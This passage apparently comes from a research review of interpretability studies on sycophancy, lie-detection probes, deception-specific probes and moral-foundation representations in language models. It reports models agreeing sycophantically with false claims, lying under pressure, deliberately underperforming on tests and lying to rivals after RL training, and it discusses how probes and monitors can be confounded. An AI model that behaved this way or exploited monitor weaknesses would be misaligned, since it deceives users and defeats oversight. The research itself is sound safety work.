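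By Bok's definitions, however, all four could be secrets, because he hides the letter on purpose. Raters should therefore score privacy, secrecy and wrongness on separate scales instead of choosing one label. A second set of stories should vary whether he hides the letter or merely doesn't mention it. A model might separate the concepts by one of these criteria and not the other.

To test steering, the model could play the father and answer questions about the letters. Strengthening privacy should make him less forthcoming with people who have no stake in the matter. If it also made him hide the state of his eyesight from Ruth, steering for privacy would have produced the guilty kind of secrecy as a side effect.

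## Are honest and dishonest versions of the same behaviour kept apart?

Ruth's two dinners involve the same words but differ in honesty. Similarly, a "yes" can be sincere or sycophantic, and a false statement can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play. Researchers have tested for these distinctions inside models more directly than for the one between persuasion and manipulation, partly because replies are easier to label when the question has a right answer.

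### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

The clearest evidence of separation comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, but reliably answers 6 when nobody suggests otherwise, this is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, this is genuine agreement. The third behaviour, sycophantic praise, is exaggerated flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

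The questions came from nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of factual statements on topics such as cities, Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. To make sure the model knew the answers, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts and rated the right answer about 2.7 times as likely as any other. They tested five chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer, which is the mean activation at the end of replies showing that behaviour minus the mean at the end of all other replies.

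The results for sycophantic and genuine agreement depend on the layer, as Godoy Ortiz's results did. In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. These layers distinguished agreement from disagreement but hardly distinguished the two kinds of agreement. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and on arithmetic the vectors separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. From layer 30 the vectors partly converged again. The praise vector had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement vectors throughout. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar change with depth, and its agreeing replies could be classified as sycophantic or genuine with 53 per cent accuracy in early layers and 93 per cent in late ones.

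Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models with each vector. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers. The last column gives the share of layers at which steering was selective, meaning that it moved the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as either of the other behaviours.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
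|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
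| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The starting rates make it hard to interpret these figures as evidence of causal separation. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the incorrect ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered sycophantic agreement upwards from about zero and genuine agreement downwards from its maximum. Both interventions would look selective even if the model had only one direction for agreement. Steering up along it would make the model accept more incorrect claims, but genuine agreement could not rise. Steering down would reduce genuine agreement, but sycophantic agreement could hardly fall.

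A harder test in Qwen3-30B left more room for side effects. It used 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, without the filter. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of replies agreed with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) and 6.2 per cent agreed with true claims (genuine agreement). Steering against sycophantic agreement cut it by 4.5 points and cut genuine agreement by 0.2. The ratio of these changes makes the steering look more selective than it was, because there was much less genuine agreement to lose. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9 per cent and genuine agreement by 3 per cent. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. A single agreement direction would not easily explain this pattern, but the effects are small.

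The last test used long conversations in which the user kept pressing a false assumption. The sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine-agreement vector only 0.02 turns earlier. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

### Sycophantic or merely false?

Even if the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately, it may be distinguishing them by truth rather than sincerity. In this study, every sycophantic agreement is a false statement and every genuine agreement is a true one. A model that represented agreement and truth, but nothing about wanting to please, could produce the same results.

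To see how, suppose that agreeing adds a vector A to the activation and disagreeing adds −A. Suppose also that a true reply adds T and a false one adds −T. The four kinds of reply are then:

- genuine agreement: A + T
- sycophantic agreement: A − T
- correct disagreement: −A + T
- incorrect disagreement: −A − T

If all four are equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three gives a vector of 4/3 (A + T) for genuine agreement and 4/3 (A − T) for sycophantic agreement. If A and T are perpendicular, the cosine between these vectors is

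(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

When the truth vector T is 7 per cent as long as the agreement vector A, the cosine is 0.99, and when T is 93 per cent as long, the cosine is 0.07. The change Vennemeyer and colleagues saw between early and middle layers may therefore simply mean that the model needs more layers to compute whether a statement is true than whether it agrees with the user.

This also makes steering selective, because adding A − T pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they tend to cancel when the user is right, because the push towards falsehood then opposes that answer.

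The position of the signal fits this explanation. In a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC averaged 0.98 at the end of the reply but only 0.62 two tokens earlier. A signal about whether a statement is true should appear once the statement is nearly complete, although a signal about sycophancy might also appear late.

A sycophantic answer can be true. Suppose Ruth agrees with everything her father says about driving, and he happens to be right about a speed limit. Her "yes" is still sycophantic, because she would have said it whatever he claimed, but Vennemeyer and colleagues would label it genuine. An experimenter could find such cases in a model by changing the user's claim and checking whether the answer changes with it. As a second control, the experimenter could have the model state that 18 − 12 is 5 when no user has suggested it. If that statement scored as high on the sycophancy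 vector as agreement with a mistaken user, the vector would be detecting falsehood rather than sycophancy.

People object to sycophancy partly because it can involve knowingly endorsing a falsehood, so the separation still has practical value. It would help a monitor detect when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user. It would be less useful for opinions, where there may be no right answer.

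### Warmth and flattery

Kind and flattering replies can also use the same words, and there is seldom a correct answer that researchers can use to label them. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating all the praise in their data as sycophantic. They described some users as mathematics professors at the California Institute of Technology, so calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 could hardly be sincere. Their praise vector therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes flattery from deserved praise.

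Research on emotion concepts addresses this question through warmth. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as *loving*, *calm* and *desperate*. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

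Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had high cosine similarity, while those for opposites, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarity. The vectors varied most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and their positions on it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness. The readouts also depended on more than emotional vocabulary. In a message from a user who reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" readout in later layers.

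The "loving" vector is the most relevant to warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages whose emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the model's reply. In all eight, the "loving" readout was higher just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Yet several of the replies contradicted the user. When one user had put a whole pension into a new cryptocurrency, the model said it was concerned about the decision. When another planned to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep, the model called this risky. Since the "loving" readout can be high before a frank reply, it would be a poor detector of flattery.

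Steering experiments suggest a closer, causal connection. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion vectors affect how often the model is sycophantic. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, an article on the forum LessWrong that summarises the finding, these vectors include *loving*, *happy* and *calm*, and suppressing positive emotions makes the model less sycophantic but harsher.

The model may still have separate concepts for warmth and flattery, because one cause can affect two different behaviours. A bad mood, for example, may make a shop assistant both less flattering and ruder to customers. The vectors came from stories about characters who felt an emotion, without a matched set about characters who faked it. To separate the two concepts, an experimenter would need stories in which the same compliment is sometimes sincere and sometimes not, along with replies that are warm but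 disagree and replies that are cold but give in.

In the two Qwen models, steering praise hardly changed agreement, so a model that compliments users more won't necessarily defer to them more. Warmth may affect sycophancy in a way that a vector for compliments doesn't capture. But the two studies used different models and different measures of sycophancy, so their results may not conflict.

### Lies, mistakes and performances

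False statements need finer distinctions than agreement does. Ruth's false statement that the optician was worried could belong to any of four situations.

| Situation | Does Ruth believe it? | Is she trying to mislead anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| She misheard the optician | Yes | No |
| She wants her father's garage | No | Yes |
| She is reading her part in a play | No | No |
| Her brother asks her to tell him a lie, and she chooses this one | No | No |

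*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception in a way that requires an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Only the garage case fits this definition. A broader definition of lying, as stating what one believes to be false, also covers the play and the brother. A detector of false statements would flag all four cases. Probes for deceit can also miss harm done from sincere conviction, as Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

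Experiments that use factual questions usually exclude honest mistakes instead of testing them. The filter in the sycophancy study did this, and the lie-detector test described next kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly. This makes the labels cleaner, but a high score then doesn't show whether a probe would wrongly flag honest mistakes. A probe that has learned superficial signs of false answers might flag them, while one that tracks what the model treats as true should not.

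### A stress test with flat-earthers and wizards

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether lie-detection probes still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, told the model who to be. For each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions, three models gave one answer in character and one as an ordinary assistant, which makes 8,916 answers.

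The paper counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Under this definition, a model lies when it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat. The paper uses this definition for safety reasons, because a user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it. Most of the earlier probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could succeed by detecting the character in the prompt, since every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an assistant prompt. In the second version, von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

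They also built three smaller tests, each setting truth against a property that might be mistaken for it. In one, the false answer was more likely than the true one. In another, the false answer matched the private belief of a character, such as Nora, who thinks 7 × 6 is 13. In the third, only the false answer followed an instruction. For example, the prompt required the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs in Llama for five earlier probes and a new one. A probe that scores below 0.5 tends to rank lies as more truthful than true answers.

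| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Private-belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The same facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with an incentive to lie or be truthful | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
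| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most damaging results are in the obedience column, where all but one of the earlier probes ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. The exception ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. Since chat models learn to be both honest and obedient, a probe can easily track obedience instead of honesty. A monitor with this fault would be most misleading when an operator instructs a model to lie.

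von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, together with questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. For these questions they supplied both the obedient lie and the disobedient truth, so obedience could no longer stand in for truth. As they point out, the perfect scores on the last three tests are not surprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confusions. The score of 0.98 after the character prompts is more informative, as the probe had seen no such characters in training. Its AUROC stayed at 0.90 or higher across the three models, and fictional characters were the hardest for it.

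The three tests don't cover every possible confusion. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.17 after the character prompts.

These results are good evidence that a model's usual answer remains readable while it plays a character who disagrees, but they are not evidence that the model separates lying from acting. The new probe gives a low truth score to a flat-earther's sincere-sounding speech, and would presumably give one to a real attempt to mislead. Telling the two apart would require a probe trained on the contrast between them.

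### Probes for particular kinds of deception

One possible response is to train a probe for each kind of dishonesty. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from a method that pairs a true statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with each of two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest, the other to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. Because the statement is the same in both cases and the experimenters ignore its last five tokens, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

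Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of facts accounted for only 2.5 per cent in Gemma. The team then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

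The standard honest-or-deceptive probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice was made after seeing the results. The gain is not all luck, though, because when each dataset was split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

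The largest gain was on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On deliberate underperformance in tests, a probe for concealment raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. When the model was explicitly told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, which left almost no room for improvement.

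A fairer test is to choose the kind of deception first and then check whether the matching probe does best. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 datasets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. So the probes are partly specific to their targets, but on several datasets many of the probes did well, which suggests a common signal of deceptive intent.

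The scores of the probes for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, false alarms and forgery had an average correlation of about 0.85. People usually judge forgery much more harshly than a white lie, yet these probes mostly flagged the same texts. The probe for overt lies belonged to a less closely correlated group with the probes for bluffing and concealment. This grouping may reflect the difference between a lie and a fib, but it could also come from the wording of the prompts, which strongly affects these probes.

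Seven control prompts concerned behaviour that is not deceptive, such as role play, joking and ignorance, and their probes formed a separate group. This is modest evidence that Gemma represents an instruction to deceive differently from an instruction to play a role or a lack of knowledge.

The standard probe, by contrast, flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose prompt told it to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting facts. A probe for overt lies classed the same reply as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may class honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues isolated this confusion between obedience and truth with their brackets.

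### Told to deceive, or lying?

A probe trained on instructions may detect the instruction and not the lie. How serious this is depends on how often the two go together, and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for it. Take a set of conversations in which half the prompts ask for honesty and half for a lie. Let d_honest be the rate at which the model lies after an honest instruction, and d_deceptive the rate after a deceptive one. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree at a rate of

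½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The labels agree when the model doesn't lie after an honest instruction, or lies after a deceptive one. Each half of the data contributes equally. The formula assumes that every answer is either true or a lie, and that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie.

Suppose a model lies 5 per cent of the time after honest instructions and 95 per cent of the time after deceptive ones. In 1,000 conversations, split equally between the two, it would lie despite honest instructions in 25 and refuse to lie despite deceptive ones in 25. A probe that detected only the instruction would be right about the other 950, so it would be 95 per cent accurate as a lie detector. Its developer could discover the mistake only by looking at the 50 conversations in which the instruction and the behaviour differ.

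If a model always lies when told to lie and never lies when told to be honest, the instruction and the behaviour match in every conversation. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More data of the same kind cannot then show whether a probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie. Gemma 2 9B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed perfect aliasing in a simple game, lying 0 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 100 per cent when told to lie. Llama 3.1 8B followed the instructions less reliably, with lying rates of 11.8 and 68.8 per cent, so the instruction and the behaviour matched only 78.5 per cent of the time.

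Jayabahu also trained probes on replies that stated nothing false after either instruction. The probes still distinguished the instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989, though this fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 on new conversations and new wordings. Probes can therefore tell the instructions apart accurately even when there are no lies to detect.

The sycophancy study has the same problem in another form. Agreeing replies are labelled "sycophantic" exactly when they are labelled "false", so these replies can't be used to separate the two concepts.

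Aliasing can also make a probe look worse than it is. In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. If an experimenter trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value always matches the answer the game requires, so the probe may learn the required answer instead. Such a probe will rank the values backwards in conversations with rivals, where the required answer is always the opposite of the true value.

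This happened in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, which lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, while a probe trained on both groups reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still perfectly readable, so the first probe's near-zero score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it.

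The comparison is not quite fair, because the second probe had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. When an instructed version of Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the model, which makes simple copying less likely. But a probe can read a value that the model doesn't use. Steering along the better truth probe changed the instructed model's answers less than steering along the worse one, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

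Both studies of lying address this problem by including cases where the labels disagree. Jayabahu added rivals, and von Klinski and colleagues added truthful answers that break an instruction. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to add cases where the flatterer happens to be right.

### Is role play deception at all?

Better labels help only if experimenters agree on what counts as deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that experimenters often can't be sure what does. An actor says false things to an audience that knows they are false. A model told to play a dishonest character may be doing the same, in which case it has no intention to mislead that a probe could find.

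In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as if narrating a novel. When told to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity. Most of the models Smith and colleagues tested rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible in real use than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed a safety researcher.

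This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a scenario is realistic draws attention to the possibility that it isn't. A model might identify a scene as fictional when asked about it without representing it that way when responding to the scene itself.

A prompt may sometimes change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, like Ruth's when she misheard the optician.

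Obedience can also look like deception. In another of their examples, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, then said it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Since it disclosed this, it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user.

The disagreement affects how to score a probe, because the same output could be wrong under one standard and right under the other. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a failure if a probe does not flag a statement a model makes while playing a flat-earther, because the statement contradicts the model's usual answer. For Natarajan and colleagues, a probe fails if it flags a piece of fiction, because fiction is innocuous.

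Suppose a test contains 100 truthful replies, 60 attempts to mislead and 40 false statements made in role play. A perfect detector of intent to mislead scores the role play the same as the truthful replies. If the experimenter counts role play as lying, this detector's AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. A perfect detector of falsehood scores the role play the same as the attempts to mislead. If the experimenter counts role play as honest, this detector's AUROC is (100 × 1 + 40 × 0.5) / 140, or about 0.86. Experimenters should report role play separately, because the way they label it can lower a perfect detector's score.

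This ambiguity may explain some of the low scores, but not all of them. If neither the true nor the false replies in a dataset involve any intention to mislead, a detector of intent should score about 0.5. The standard probe's 0.374 on MASK and the 0.33 for "Did you lie?" after character prompts are lower, which suggests these probes were tracking something else, such as whether the model was following instructions.

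## Do models separate kinds of moral concern, or only right from wrong?

Natarajan and colleagues' probes for white lies and for forgery mostly flagged the same texts, so it is unclear how much models represent about wrongdoing beyond the fact that it is wrong. A model with only a good–bad axis could distinguish manipulation from persuasion only by how bad each is. It could not distinguish Ruth's lie about the optician from an equally bad act of another kind, such as selling her father's car without asking him. Researchers have looked for distinctions between kinds of wrong, but the kinds they chose are much further apart than persuasion and manipulation.

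### Several concerns or one

Most of this research uses Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. In this theory, people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Some versions add liberty and oppression. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" group, which protects individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity form a "binding" group, which holds communities together. Ruth's lie would probably count as cheating, while mocking her father's eyesight would count as harm.

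A rival view, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's Theory of Dyadic Morality, holds that moral judgments depend largely on perceiving one party as harming another. On this view, someone who condemns spitting on an altar perceives a victim, perhaps God or the congregation. Research on people supports a position between the two views. Questionnaires often yield several dimensions that correlate with one another, and brain scans show overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity for the different foundations.

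Under the single-axis hypothesis, every vector from neutral text to some kind of wrongdoing would point along the same axis, so the cosines between these vectors would all be close to 1.

### Vectors from vignettes

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five main foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. The researchers started from published one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a man snickering at a cancer patient, and had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, for a total of over 200 per foundation. They made a similar set about breaches of social convention and used it as the contrast for each foundation's difference-in-means vector.

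They then projected Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, onto these vectors. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts scored higher than non-moral posts at the best layer. The separation was modest, with the median AUROC across base models ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. The consistent direction also partly reflects the choice of layer, because Yu and colleagues considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was reversed in a third of the layers.

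These results don't rule out a single good–bad axis. Snickering at a cancer patient is worse than breaking a convention, so a model that represented only how bad an act is could pass this test for every foundation. Yu and colleagues checked that the moral vignettes were not uniformly more negative in wording, but that check doesn't settle the question, because neutral words can describe a terrible act.

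Comparing the foundations with each other is more informative, and the results varied widely. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of sanctity and authority posts differed by 0.82 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this is enough to tell a sanctity post from an authority post about 72 per cent of the time. For loyalty and authority, the difference was only 0.07, or about 52 per cent. Across all 14 models, this difference never exceeded 0.27, or about 58 per cent. The models may still separate loyalty from authority, since a vector built from vignettes may transfer poorly to Reddit posts. Contrasting each foundation with all the others wouldn't solve this problem, because the arithmetic alone makes the resulting vectors look separate.

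Yu and colleagues conclude that separable foundations support pluralism over Schein and Gray's harm-based account. That inference is doubtful, because Schein and Gray can accept that a mind or a model represents spitting on an altar and hitting a child differently. They claim that people condemn both acts because they perceive harm in both. An experimenter could test the equivalent claim in a model by ablating its harm direction and checking whether it still judged the spitting wrong.

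### Six probes and what they share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used closer contrasts. Its dataset had 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each foundation in three OLMo models and compared the directions the probes learned.

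Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer, but on only 16 test sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79 per cent. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26 at a middle layer. This is far below the value near 1 that a single axis would produce, but well above zero.

Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part of length s and a part specific to its foundation, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then s², so a cosine of 0.26 means s is about 0.51. The shared part accounts for 26 per cent of each direction's squared length, and the specific part for the other 74 per cent.

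Some of that 74 per cent must be noise, because each probe learned 2,049 numbers from 64 sentences. To check how stable the directions were, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples of its sentence pairs. From layer 6 onwards, the average cosine between the new directions and the original was above 0.8, with one marginal exception. But the resamples reused the original sentences, so this is an easier test than comparing directions learned from separate halves of the data. If two directions for the same foundation, learned from separate data, had a cosine of only 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the cosine between foundations from 0.26 to about 0.52.

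A comparison across datasets supports this concern. Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-in-means vectors in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original published vignettes and compared them with vectors from the main dataset. Vectors for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets, while vectors for different foundations within the vignette set had cosines averaging 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Noise may explain the poor match, since there were only five vignettes per foundation. Still, to show that the care vector represents care, one would need to find that it is closer to the other dataset's care vector than to that dataset's fairness vector.

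### Is the shared part moral?

Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, to test whether any six probes would share this much. These probes were just as accurate, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.013. The shared part of the moral directions therefore doesn't come merely from contrasting marked text with neutral text.

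When the non-moral probes all shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, much as Gangloff's single baseline made unrelated mathematical concepts look alike. If the mean activations of all the groups, including the neutral one, are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the neutral mean from each of the others gives vectors with a cosine of exactly 0.5. The vectors for the five moral foundations also share a baseline, since each is contrasted with social convention.

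The comparison with non-moral concepts is less conclusive than the difference between 0.26 and 0.013 makes it look. Tense, grammaticality and topic have little to do with one another, whereas the six foundations all concern how people treat each other and what they value. Six emotions or six kinds of crime might also share a component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and that the experiments did not control for this. The shared component could therefore represent emotional charge rather than morality.

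The probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones, so what they share may be closer to a signal that a text raises a moral issue than to a good–bad axis. A model could use such a signal for both of Ruth's dinners without representing that only one involved a wrong.

### Does the geometry match the theory?

Neither study found the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. In 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested, fairness was closer to authority than to care, the foundation the theory pairs it with. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority.

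Reblitz-Richardson tested the grouping by comparing the predicted split with every other way to divide six foundations into two groups of three. There are only 10 distinct splits, so even if the predicted one had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. Because the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, its failure to do so is no evidence against the theory. The predicted split never ranked above fourth of the ten in the 1-billion-parameter model, which is slightly more informative.

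The two studies used different models, texts and contrasts, but their geometries are more like each other than like the theory. At the middle layer where the six probes' average cosine was 0.26, fairness, loyalty and authority averaged 0.30 with each other. Care averaged 0.23 with those three, and sanctity 0.25. Yu and colleagues also describe fairness, loyalty and authority as close together, with care and sanctity each on its own. The differences between these cosines are small enough to be noise, and Reblitz-Richardson reports that the most consistent pattern across layers is a different one, in which care and sanctity pair up. But loyalty and authority were the closest pair at this layer too, with a cosine of 0.33.

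A third study also found that loyalty and authority were hard to separate. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on Llama 3.1 to sort sentences into ten classes, the virtue and vice of each foundation. It was right 65.6 per cent of the time in English and about 63 per cent in Chinese, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Its confidence was highest for sanctity, and it often confused loyalty with authority. Each sentence contained a word from a published moral dictionary, such as *loyal* or *traitor*, so the probe may have relied partly on vocabulary.

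A probe tested in a language it wasn't trained on can't rely on exact words. For each class, Hu and colleagues trained a probe in either Chinese or English and tested it in the other language. Probes for the vice of sanctity transferred well in both directions, while those for the vices of fairness and authority transferred poorly in both. Others transferred better in one direction. Accuracy on care was 28 percentage points higher from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese, while accuracy on the virtue of sanctity was 30 points higher from English to Chinese.

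Hu and colleagues explain the result for care through *ren*, a Confucian ideal of benevolence that is broader than avoiding harm. This is possible, but the dictionaries also differ. The Chinese one lists incorruptibility under loyalty, whereas an English speaker would more likely put it under fairness. Transfer may therefore be poor because the same label covers different concepts in the two datasets, in which case we would learn little about how the model represents either concept.

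### Good and bad within one concern

Differences in how a model represents separate moral foundations show whether it distinguishes kinds of moral concern. Persuasion and manipulation are more like the virtue and vice of a single foundation, because they share a subject but differ in moral standing.

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared virtues with vices in 23 models. They used short descriptions of everyday actions, which people had rated for how strongly each exemplified a category such as care or harm. For each category, they averaged the activations of the most typical actions, after subtracting the mean over all actions. They then took the cosine between the virtue and vice averages for each moral foundation.

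Two of the five cosines in the table are positive. If the good–bad distinction dominated these activations, virtue and vice would point in roughly opposite directions and all five would be negative. The last column gives the length of the good–bad difference, G, relative to the topic, T, calculated from the cosine with the formula used earlier for agreement and truth. This assumes that a foundation's virtue is T + G, its vice is T − G, and T and G are perpendicular.

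| Foundation | Mean cosine of virtue and vice | Models with a positive cosine, out of 23 | Length of G relative to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 | 0.46 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 | 1.35 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 | 1.88 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 | 2.65 |

For authority, the shared topic outweighs the moral difference, but the reverse is true for sanctity. This counts against the idea that a single good–bad axis organises all of a model's moral representations, though such an axis might still exist as a smaller component.

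Li and colleagues interpret a positive cosine as a failure to separate virtue from vice, but a probe can succeed even when two averages are nearly parallel, as in model A. Their probes do suggest the information is hard to read. The best one recovered about a quarter of the variation in the ratings across all ten categories. However, each rating came from a single person, so some of that variation was probably disagreement between raters, which no probe could have predicted.

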